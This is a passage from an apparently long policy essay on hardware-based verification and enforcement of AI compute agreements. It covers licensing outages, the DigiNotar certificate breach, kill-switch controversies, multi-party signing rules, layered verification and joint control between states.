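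The outage disrupted new requests more than work already under way. In a shorter report, Google (2025) noted that it did not affect infrastructure customers were already using. If a compute authority approved only the start of each job, an outage there would likewise delay new jobs and repairs but not jobs already running.

If accelerators need live approval to keep running, the losses are larger. A licensing service that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 8.76 hours a year. If 100,000 accelerators rely on it and hold no approvals in reserve, they lose about 876,000 chip-hours a year, the same as if only 100 of them were broken all year. A company can move work away from 100 broken chips, but it can't do so when all 100,000 stop together, and neither can competitors that use the same service.

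A live check may also depend on several services. To license an attested GPU, the authority might need its own server, the GPU maker's revocation service and store of reference values, the CPU maker's attestation service and a network connection. If each of these five is available 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five are available at the same time 0.999^5, or 99.5 per cent, of the time. Expected downtime rises from 8.8 hours a year for a single service to nearly 44 for the whole check.

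A restart could also overload the server. If 100,000 waiting accelerators each retried every ten seconds, the server would receive 10,000 requests a second as soon as it came back. Google's remedy is to make each machine wait for a random time that grows after every failed attempt. This would not be enough for Petrie's embedded off-switches after a power cut, because every security block would need a new licence. With 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, the authority would have to sign a billion licences, which would take 2.8 hours at 100,000 signatures a second.

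Advocates of licensing have a good answer to short outages, which is to issue approvals that outlast them. A one-day licence renewed every six hours would have covered the June outage several times over. It would not protect against the licensing authority going bankrupt, losing its funding or ending up on the opposing side in a war.

Another answer is to run several copies of the service. If three copies each failed 0.1 per cent of the time, independently, and any two were enough, the service would be down for about 95 seconds a year. But real copies may not fail independently. Google Cloud reported that a power failure in London in October 2026 disrupted Apigee X, a service that manages connections between programs. Apigee X keeps three copies of its data, which Google meant to place in separate zones, but a scheduling error had put two in the same zone. When that zone lost power, the remaining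 copy could not form a majority, and the service returned errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes, equal to about 280 years of downtime at the rate calculated above. The same mistake could disable a scheme that required approval from several parties if most of them used one data centre.

Google also promised to make Service Control fail open, so that the service would still answer requests if one check broke. This looks reasonable for quotas, since a few hours of excess use does little harm. It might be tolerable for a compute rule too. In three hours without checks, 100,000 accelerators at 4 × 10^14 FLOPs a second would perform 4.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 0.4 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP ceiling.

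Google's change applies inside the central service, so a violator could not exploit it by unplugging a cable to create an outage, which is the usual objection. A licensing authority could make a similar change, so that its server kept signing short licences for chips in good standing if the program that examined a cluster's evidence crashed. A Prover might still try to crash the program with a malformed report, so the authority would have to limit how many of these licences it issued in a row. None of this would help if the whole server were unreachable.

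Google's other main promise was to roll out worldwide changes gradually, leaving time to detect errors. An authority could similarly try each new rule on 1 per cent of chips before applying it to the rest. Violators on the other 99 per cent would get a little more time, but that seems acceptable for changes to rules and software, which can stop every honest cluster if they go wrong. Refusals aimed at particular chips could still take effect at once.

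### Compromise

An outage is obvious within minutes, but stolen signing power can go unnoticed for weeks. The best-known example happened at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. In 2011, browsers accepted certificates from hundreds of such organisations, any of which could vouch for almost any site.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and had created at least 531 false certificates by late July, including one for all of Google's sites. With that certificate, someone could pose as Google and read the traffic of people who thought their connection to Gmail was private. The Dutch security company Fox-IT, which investigated the breach, found signs that this had affected about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar kept its secret keys in protected hardware, but the intruder controlled servers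 that could send signing commands to that hardware.

DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and made no public announcement. The breach became public only at the end of August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Because the intruder had tampered with the logs, nobody could produce a reliable list of false certificates to revoke, so browser makers stopped accepting all DigiNotar certificates.

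That decision also affected honest users. Many Dutch government services relied on DigiNotar, so the government asked Microsoft to delay its security update in the Netherlands by a week to give those services time to obtain new certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

A compute authority would have several keys and components to protect, and the damage from a compromise would depend on which one failed.

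| What fails | What an attacker could do | What it affects | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's secret key | Sign false reports in that chip's name | One chip | Revoke the chip's certificate |
| The key that signs licences | License any chip, including chips the authority has refused | Every chip that accepts the key | Give every chip a new public key, which is impossible if the old one is part of the circuit |
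| The key that signs firmware | Load firmware that ignores licences or disables the chip | Every chip that accepts the key | Move every chip to a new key, if the design allows it |
| The manufacturer's root certificate key | Certify imitation chips as genuine | Every Verifier that trusts the root | Issue a new root and new certificates |
| The permanent start-up code | Bypass the checks that follow it | Every chip with that code | Usually replace the chips |

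Forged licences would be hard to notice because they would carry a valid signature and the authority would have no record of them. It might learn of the theft only when it found a chip running that it had refused to license, or when a cluster used more power than its licensed chips would need.

Sites with DigiNotar certificates could also recover by buying new ones from a competitor within days, but under a compute authority, the owner of a chip that accepts licences from only one key couldn't switch to another supplier.

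For Nvidia's chips, most of the table concerns one company, Nvidia, which also supplies the reference values and reports whether certificates have been revoked. A Verifier can keep its own copies of certificates and reference values in case Nvidia's servers go down, but the copies don't protect against a false value that Nvidia has signed by mistake, after a breach or under government pressure.

Outsiders also have trouble checking Nvidia's work. Gu and colleagues found that most parts of the H100's confidential-computing system were either locked inside the chip or available only as compiled programs without source code. They could not establish which part of the chip produces its attestation reports, because Nvidia engineers named one security engine in a talk and a different one appears in the company's patents. They considered the discrepancy harmless, since both engines are inside the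 trusted boundary, but a regulator would normally want to know which component it was trusting.

Enforcement also depends on the CPU makers. As Gu and colleagues explain, anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine on the CPU also defeats the GPU's protection, and researchers have published many flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions. Researchers with physical access to machines have also extracted attestation keys from commercial processors.

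Manufacturers can correct some flaws by updating firmware, but not flaws in the start-up code or the circuits, which cannot be changed after the chip is made. This permanence makes them useful as a root of trust, because nobody can substitute a tampered version, but it also means the manufacturer cannot repair them. Replacing the chips in a cluster of 100,000 would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each.

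If many chips share a key, revoking it stops all of them. Suppose an attacker extracts a key that 100,000 chips share and uses it to sign false reports for 1,000 of them. The Verifier can't distinguish these from genuine reports, so it must either accept the reports from all 100,000 chips or reject them all, including the 99,000 genuine ones. The H100 avoids part of this problem because every chip has its own key. But if a common flaw let owners extract those keys cheaply, the Verifier could no longer identify the safe ones, much like the browser makers in 2011. A temporary solution would be to keep licensing the affected chips while inspectors guarded the buildings, which would be practical for a few large data centres but not for thousands of small ones.

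Advocates of these mechanisms accept that determined attackers will break some devices. Ansari argues that devices need to make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with seals and cameras at nuclear sites, but don't need to resist it absolutely. This argument is strong when the aim is verification, because the other parties can discover a broken seal while they can still respond. It is weaker when the aim is enforcement, because the authority needs the chips to stop even when a Prover is willing to break the rule openly and leave evidence.

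Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, think a slower, open process with expert review could probably produce much more secure hardware. Chipmakers compromise on testing to get new products out quickly, and they design security features for commercial customers, who face weaker attackers and are poorly equipped to judge the result. Aarne and Petrie seem right, but a better process would reduce the number of flaws without changing what happens when someone finds one that every chip shares.

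Aarne and Petrie also describe the most dangerous form the discovery of a flaw could take. In their scenario, several states build the same rules into their chips, which accept new rules only if every state signs them. One state secretly finds a flaw that lets it free its own chips from the rules. It could then block any change to the rules by withholding its signature, and the other states would remain bound. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could lead important states to reject such an agreement.

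A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first would give it a 75 per cent chance of winning, doing so is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe. A catastrophe risk of just over 11 per cent would bring this below 1, so the state should stay in. If a secret flaw raises its chance of winning to 95 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.425, and only a catastrophe risk above about 30 per cent would deter it.

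An agreement based on verification alone is less vulnerable to this. The others could stop complying as soon as they detected the violation, because nothing in their chips would prevent it. Aarne and Petrie judge that such an agreement would probably be more stable, provided that verification worked. Their conclusion is a good reason not to build a binding switch into every chip just because it is technically feasible.

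### Misuse by whoever holds the switch

A central system can work perfectly and still harm the people who depend on it. In July 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that customers had bought for their Kindle e-readers, because the seller had no right to sell the book. Amazon deleted them through the same connection it used to deliver books, without any equipment failure or break-in. It gave refunds and later apologised.

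The dispute over AI chips concerns the same kind of power on a much larger scale. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a post denying the allegations. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described him as a former US government cybersecurity official and the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public.

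Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also rejected proposals from US policymakers to add such controls. It argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because one weakness could let them disable machines everywhere. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centres. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

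Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy a chip that the US government could turn off. But its security argument doesn't depend on that motive, and the DigiNotar case supports it. The point about hospitals and airports is easier to answer, because Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement features only on specialised AI chips, and an authority could exempt other products or small installations.

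Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities obtain the key. Nvidia wrote that researchers had found fundamental flaws in the system, and that it had undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. This points to a somewhat different lesson from Nvidia's, because the control failed to bind the people it was meant for.

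The US government announced the Clipper chip's backdoor openly and divided each key between two agencies so that neither could listen alone. But both agencies belonged to the same government, so the split did little to reassure foreign buyers. The case is evidence that even a disclosed mechanism can fail if its users don't trust whoever controls it.

The term "kill switch" covers mechanisms that differ in whether buyers know about them and who can operate them. One kind is a secret backdoor, which the manufacturer or a government hides from the chip's owner. A second kind is disclosed but controlled by one state. Infobae reported that Representative Foster plans to propose operating licences, which would be of this kind. A third kind is public and jointly controlled, so no state can operate it alone.

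| Objection | Secret backdoor | Disclosed, one state in control | Disclosed, joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners cannot consent or prepare | Applies fully | Mostly answered, though foreign buyers may have no alternative | Mostly answered for states that take part |
| Outsiders cannot check the design | Applies fully | Answered only if the design is public and someone can compare chips with it | Same, but rival experts have a reason to look |
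| A thief could take over | Applies, and nobody outside is looking for the weakness | Applies, especially with a single signing key | Harder with several keys, but a shared flaw remains |
| The holder could use it for other ends | Applies, perhaps without detection | Applies, but in public view | Applies only if enough parties agree |
| An outage could stop honest users | Usually not, since chips run until someone acts | Applies if chips need renewals | Applies, and a disagreement could also delay renewals |

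Nvidia's objections are conclusive against a secret backdoor, which would also be useless for verification because its owner could not present evidence from it without revealing that it existed. The objections about theft and misuse remain serious for a disclosed mechanism, but the objection about secrecy does not apply. Nvidia's post tends not to distinguish between secret backdoors and disclosed mechanisms.

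Disclosure does not end suspicion either. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public American encryption standards. They expect such weaknesses to be even harder to find in physical protections, where the science is less developed. A state might accept an openly described licensing system and still fear that the chip contained an undisclosed way to restrict its use further. Aarne and Petrie therefore would not let one bloc of countries design the guarantee processors that another bloc has to use.

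This also explains why Nvidia's denial could not settle China's complaint. Outsiders have to take the company's word that no switch exists, because so much of the design is closed. China's accusation is not evidence that there is one, either.

Nvidia's position has since become less clear. In 2025 it contrasted built-in switches with optional software that users control, such as the feature that lets owners erase a lost phone. It will now require some overseas cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the results will support audits by the US Commerce Department, and Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery.

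For those customers, the software is no longer optional. It is disclosed, however, and the announcement does not mention any ability to disable a chip. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties. The company could presumably refuse further sales, a powerful threat that requires no switch in the hardware. A single vendor can therefore have considerable control over AI computing even if its denials are true.

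Some of the clearest warnings about misuse come from people who want verification to succeed. Baker and colleagues write that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise information and power. Among other safeguards, they propose limiting verification to large-scale computing so that it does not intrude on smaller-scale activities. Aarne and Petrie warn that a global system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse, and the governments in charge could use it to advance their own interests.

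The power an enforcement mechanism gives its holder depends on which targets the holder can single out. A licence tied to one device would let a government stop the chips of a newspaper or a political opponent without stopping others nearby. Aarne and Petrie describe a location lock as less open to this abuse. Each chip would work only if it could verify that it was near an approved server, so whoever owned the servers could decide where chips worked but not which ones. The owner could still abuse the lock against a target that has a building to itself, as most large AI companies do.

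They argue that verification alone adds little to a government's power to restrict anyone, because users would know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse. This argument is convincing when the parties are states. But a company inside one of those states may lose its licence to operate if it refuses, in which case verification differs little from enforcement.

Another safeguard would guarantee some computing that no authority could take away. Chips could always run any job in a small enough cluster with limited bandwidth, and a workload, once approved, could stay approved permanently. If an authority used its power to punish a company, the company could still serve customers with an approved model. The same guarantee would reduce the harm from an outage. But if an authority later found the model dangerous, it could not stop those chips from running it. Small clusters would also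 need tight limits, since distributed training can combine many of them.

Aarne and Petrie's broadest defence is that governments will build such a mechanism only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that they would then impose oversight anyway, probably with less privacy and fewer parties involved. The argument has some force, since the United States already controls chip exports closely. But Aarne and Petrie compare the mechanism only with something worse. Governments could also install the mechanism during an emergency and keep it afterwards.

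Joint control would protect participating states from one another. It would offer much less protection to a company, a citizen or a small country with no vote if the states holding the keys agreed to act against them.

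## Spreading authority and removing single dependencies

An authority with one signing key can lose the key, have it copied by a thief, or use it for purposes nobody agreed to. Dividing the power to sign among several parties can reduce these risks. But the parties may fail to agree, which could stop the machines that need their agreement.

### Requiring several signatures

Under k-of-n approval, an action needs valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this, which a guarantee processor would run before accepting new firmware or rules. The processor stores k and the parties' public keys. When an update arrives, it takes five steps:

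1. It calculates the update's hash.
2. It goes through the signatures one by one and ignores any from a party that is not on its list.
3. It ignores a second signature from the same party, so that nobody can vote twice.
4. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and that party's public key.
5. It accepts the update once k different parties' signatures have passed, and rejects it if there are too few.

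When an action needs signatures from k of n parties, any k parties can impose it, and any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing to sign, because that leaves at most k − 1 signatures. Under a 5-of-7 rule, five parties can impose an action and three can block it. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too few, because if two of the seven refuse, the other five can still approve.

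Suppose a 3-of-5 rule requires signatures from any three of five parties, and each party is available to sign 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All five are available 77.4 per cent of the time, exactly four 20.4 per cent and exactly three 2.1 per cent, so approval is possible about 99.9 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Signatures needed to approve | Refusals needed to block | Chance that enough parties are available |
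|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | Over 99.999% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 99.6% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 77.4% |

Requiring several signatures also protects against theft. If each party had an independent 2 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year, an authority with a single key would have a 1 in 50 chance of losing it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of thieves obtaining at least three keys would be about 1 in 13,000.

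The threshold can vary with the decision. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update could also change k or the list of parties. Changing the list would let the parties replace a member, but it would also let five of the seven expel the other two. Changes to the list therefore need a higher threshold than ordinary rules to keep the minority protected.

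### Approving and stopping

Blocking a new restriction leaves the chips running as before, but blocking the renewal of an expiring licence stops them. If licences needed five signatures out of seven, three parties could shut down a cluster by not signing, although imposing a new rule on it would take five.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of a set of major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused. This 1-of-5 rule in the table protects users well against outages and misuse by one state. However, one friendly state could keep a violator's chips running, and a thief would need to steal only one key. A 3-of-5 rule is a compromise that requires three parties to keep a cluster running and three to stop it.

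### Shared suppliers and political blocs

These calculations assume that the parties fail independently. That would not hold if three of the five rented their signing servers from the same cloud company, and its outages caused all of their 5 per cent downtime. Those three could approve an action by themselves while the company was working, but the other two would be too few to approve anything while it was down. Approval would therefore succeed 95 per cent of the time, the same as with a single signer. If the three also used the same signing software, one flaw in it could let a thief steal enough keys to approve any action.

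Political blocs have a similar effect. If three of five states always vote together, they can impose or block any action, and the other two have no influence. If seven states under a 5-of-7 rule split into two blocs of three and one neutral state, either bloc can block any action, but neither can impose one even with the neutral state's help. An action passes only if the blocs agree or at least one state votes against its own bloc.

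Choosing parties with different suppliers, equipment and alliances would help, but every chip would still have a single guarantee processor, whose designer everyone would have to trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each design and make a guarantee processor, with both processors built into every device. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

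Both blocs would still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic gateway avoids this problem because each side uses its own equipment to check the other's. But the gateway only has to produce a record, whereas a guarantee processor has to control the chip. The second processor also makes the device more likely to fail. If each processor had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, about 2 per cent of devices would lock in that time.

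### Records that several parties keep

Whoever publishes the table of genuine devices' public keys can admit imitation chips to a protected cluster or shut out real ones. Petrie and Aarne propose that each state publish its own table, which would let outsiders spot such tampering by comparing them. The chips could also accept a key only if at least two of three tables listed it, so that one dishonest state could not add a false device or remove a real one. For this to work, each state's inspectors must record the chips at the factory themselves. If they copied the manufacturer's list, all three tables would repeat any false entries in it.

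Public logs could expose an authority that treated similar companies differently. After the DigiNotar break-in, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which anyone can add website certificates but from which nobody can delete them unnoticed. Major browsers now reject certificates without proof of logging. A compute authority could log its licences in the same way, and chips could refuse any licence without proof that it had been logged. If the log combined its entries in a tree of hashes, proving that it contained a particular licence among a million would take about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

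A thief with the signing keys would then have to publish every forged licence, so the authority would have a reliable list of forgeries, which DigiNotar never had. Companies could also see whether a competitor in the same position was getting longer licences.

Refusals are harder to expose, because an authority that ignores a request creates no record. Petrie and Aarne point out a similar problem with updates. A signature proves that a party approved an update, but proving that it did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key. Operators could log their own requests, so that anyone could see how long each had gone unanswered. The log would also reveal roughly how many chips each company was running, which many would want to keep secret. Whoever ran the log could show different versions to different readers, who would have to compare their copies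 to detect this.

Local key tables and stored approvals let machines keep working when no authority is reachable, but information about compromised devices reaches them slowly. If operators installed a new table every three months, other machines could keep accepting a stolen key for nearly that long. This gap is serious in the distributed count, where one compromised interlock could erase the record of an entire training run. Weekly lists of revoked devices would narrow it, but a violator would not install them voluntarily. Chips would therefore have to stop working if they lacked a recent list, which would bring back part of the dependence on an authority that local tables were meant to remove.

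### Rules that nobody can tighten

None of these measures protects users if enough of the signing parties agree to act against them. Aarne and Petrie propose to address this with the guaranteed minimum of computing described earlier, an irrevocable baseline that they compare to a bill of rights. A chip would fall back to the baseline when its current rules expired, so a failed negotiation would restrict users without stopping them completely. States might also find it easier to accept a vote without a veto, since an outvoted state could refuse the new rules and keep the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the baseline would satisfy a major state if relying on it meant giving up frontier research indefinitely.

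It is hard to decide how much the baseline should allow. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline would limit what the mechanism could govern, while a very strict one would be almost the same as having none. If the baseline allowed any cluster of up to 16 H100s with a 100 megabit-per-second connection, an operator with 100,000 chips could divide them into 6,250 such clusters. Rahman estimates that 4,706 of these clusters could together train a model with 10^26 FLOPs in two years. That estimate is uncertain, but his figure of 34 clusters for 10^25 FLOPs is more credible.

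The baseline's other weakness is that it is irrevocable. If it had a security flaw, nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation, and users exploiting the flaw would refuse. Designers could reduce the risk by keeping the baseline simple enough for outside experts to check thoroughly. They could also let the parties amend it by unanimous vote, but users would then have no protection against an abuse that every party supported.

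A ratchet is a related rule that allows restrictions only to be loosened. Designers could achieve this by making updates optional, since users would then install only those that gave them more freedom. The first version would have to be strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a ratchet introduced after a major AI accident that initially bans all large jobs, with exceptions added as evidence of safety accumulates. A ratchet would share the baseline's problem with patches. More efficient algorithms could also make jobs below the original limit dangerous, and the authority could not lower the limit.

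### Six layers of verification

Shared signatures do not help if all the evidence comes from one source. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. In principle, each could handle all four parts of the problem on its own, from checking declared jobs to finding hidden clusters.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed records that chips make of their own jobs | A flaw in the design could mean replacing millions of chips |
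| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical readings, combined with reruns of declared jobs | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' answers | Some people may lie convincingly |
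| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology and rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret among many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on its Gemini models listed 1,254. These layers also protect the technical ones, because a state trying to defeat its chips' security features would need people to find a flaw or alter the design, and any of them might reveal the effort. AI could weaken this protection by replacing many of the engineers, though Baker and colleagues expect people would still lead the companies and maintain the data centres.

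The three technical layers are much further from ready. Baker and colleagues expect a Prover could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. A government that wanted to start soon would have at most three fairly complete layers, all of which depend on people.

### Combining the alarms

The value of extra layers depends on how many must raise an alarm before the authority acts. Suppose each of six layers independently misses 30 per cent of violations and falsely flags 2 per cent of compliant clusters each year. If one alarm is enough, a violation escapes only when all six layers miss it, which has a probability of 0.3^6, or about 0.07 per cent. But the chance of at least one false alarm about a compliant cluster in a year is 1 − 0.98^6, or 11.4 per cent.

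| Alarms needed | Violations missed | Compliant clusters wrongly flagged each year |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 30% | 2% |
| Any one of six | 0.07% | 11.4% |
| At least two of six | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| At least three of six | 7.0% | 0.02% |
| All six | 88.2% | Almost none |

Requiring alarms from two of the six layers gives better results on both measures than relying on a single layer. Requiring alarms from all six would be useless, because a violator would need to fool only one layer.

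In practice the layers would not be fully independent. A strong security service might silence whistleblowers, coach interviewees and catch foreign spies. If these three personnel layers failed together, the six layers would be only as effective as four independent ones, and the any-one rule would miss 0.8 per cent of violations, 11 times as many as with six independent layers. Technical layers can also interfere with each other. Chips that encrypt their traffic are more secure, but network taps then need the keys to interpret what they record.

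The authority could start an inquiry after one alarm but require two for a penalty. If it monitored 20 compliant clusters, it would open about two unnecessary inquiries a year and mistakenly reach the penalty stage about once in nine years.

Baker and colleagues describe steps such an inquiry could follow. The Verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those used in arms control. It could then check more records or interview more staff at the site. If doubts remained, it could ask the Prover to allow more intrusive tests and, in an extreme case, to turn off some clusters during the investigation.

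These intermediate steps make it much safer to add verifiers than to add parties that can disable chips. People can investigate a verifier's mistake before it causes serious harm, but an off-switch stops chips immediately. If six parties could each disable a cluster alone, and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so wrongly, the cluster would face a 5.9 per cent annual chance of a wrongful shutdown. Requiring several of them to act together would lower that risk but also make a real violator harder to stop.

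Extra verifiers also create security risks. Sensors and taps could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage, and each additional system that handles a company's data is another place it could be stolen from. Baker and colleagues propose having all parties use the same simple, open designs and physically limiting how much data the devices can send out.

Designers can also make some of the most dangerous functions impossible to trigger remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps the sensors and circuits that respond to tampering separate from the guarantee processor for this reason. Someone who stole enough signing keys could still load harmful rules, but could not set off the tamper response in every chip at once.

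### Joint control between states

Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept a system in which others could outvote them. A majority could, for example, vote to slow down a type of chip that only one country used. They therefore focus on a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, all of which must sign every new rule. Smaller states could share one signature. New rules would then need consensus, but the approver least worried about AI would decide how cautious the rules were, and each extra approver would slow decisions.

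Requiring unanimous approval could also cause a shutdown. In this scheme, each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, to make sure everyone installs the latest version. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, all the chips lock. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could deliberately lock everyone else's by refusing to sign a replacement.

Aarne and Petrie would prevent this by letting a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, though, a state could publicly sign a stricter update and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. With n approvers, if an update needs a signatures and an extension needs b, at least a + b − n approvers must sign both for this to happen. With five approvers, a unanimous update and a 3-of-5 extension, three would have to cheat together. But three could also block the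 extension and shut everything down. In a group of three, any two could threaten the third with a shutdown.

Attestation would show which rules a chip was running, but a state could claim that the chips on the old rules were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to later research.

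If a state withdraws and stops signing, an agreement that needs unanimity can never change its rules again. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the first withdrawal lowers the chance that five members are available to sign from 99.6 to 96.7 per cent, the second lowers it to 77 per cent, and the third makes approval impossible. The remaining members would have to vote in replacements while there were still five of them.

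If a state withdrew from shared enforcement, its existing chips would still be restricted. It could make new chips without guarantee processors, but no country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so other states would have time to react. Under an agreement based only on verification, a state could leave and immediately use all its chips for banned work. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could start a sudden and dangerous race. That risk is probably the best argument for shared enforcement, although they still judge verification more stable overall.

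Joint control could also preserve a balance of power. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. A narrower version would give each a veto only over training runs that went beyond existing models, so that current services could continue. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use the veto mainly for bargaining, with countries that were behind asking the leader to slow down or share its technology. They call it a less explosive variant of "MAIM" (mutual assured AI malfunction), a proposal in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

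The leading state would give up the most under such a veto, so it would probably agree only if it feared the race itself. It might be more willing to share access to its models, for example by placing one on other states' protected chips. Those states could run the model privately but not copy it, and the leader could not take it back. They would then depend on the leader's goodwill only for the next model.

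Aarne and Petrie also describe a limited use of shared enforcement that more states might accept. A government could secretly divert chips and report them missing. If the parties could show that nobody would license those chips, they could restore confidence without threatening any known data centre. This would not work if one state's signature were enough for a licence, because the government that hid the chips could license them itself.

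### Cost, complexity and slow decisions

A sceptic could object that these remedies make an expensive and unproven system even more so. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. For 16,384 accelerators worth $490 million, that would be an increase from about $25 million to $49 million. They think companies would tolerate up to 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, but guess that 20 per cent would be acceptable with high-level support. Duplicate hardware is therefore plausible for a treaty between major powers, but probably too expensive for ordinary regulation.

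Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Ansari points out that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and hardware enforcement, are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering and 4 more years to deploy it widely. Hardware controls also depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the development would take. A second design from a rival bloc could easily add to the delay.

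Political agreement on shared control could take even longer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Shared control would face all three, because governments would have to agree on who holds keys, who can replace a member and whose courts hear complaints.

The best reply to concerns about time and cost is that states need not build everything at once. They could begin with whistleblower programmes and interviews, then add sensors and taps to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues note that one sensor per rack might be enough if the Verifier accepted wider margins of error. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working version of their design for $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of the clusters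 it would govern. This reply is stronger for verification than for enforcement, which needs the least mature hardware and the most political agreement.

Slow decisions are a problem even after everything has been built. Suppose five parties take 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 days to decide whether to act against a violator. A 3-of-5 rule produces a decision after 5 days, but a rule requiring unanimity takes 60. In those 60 days, 100,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOPs, twice the ceiling used in earlier examples.

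The parties could save time by requiring fewer signatures for mild, temporary measures than for severe ones. For example, two of the five parties might be able to shorten a site's licences for a month, while stopping its chips would take four. Two hostile states could abuse this by repeating the measure every month, so the rules would have to limit how often parties could use it against the same site.
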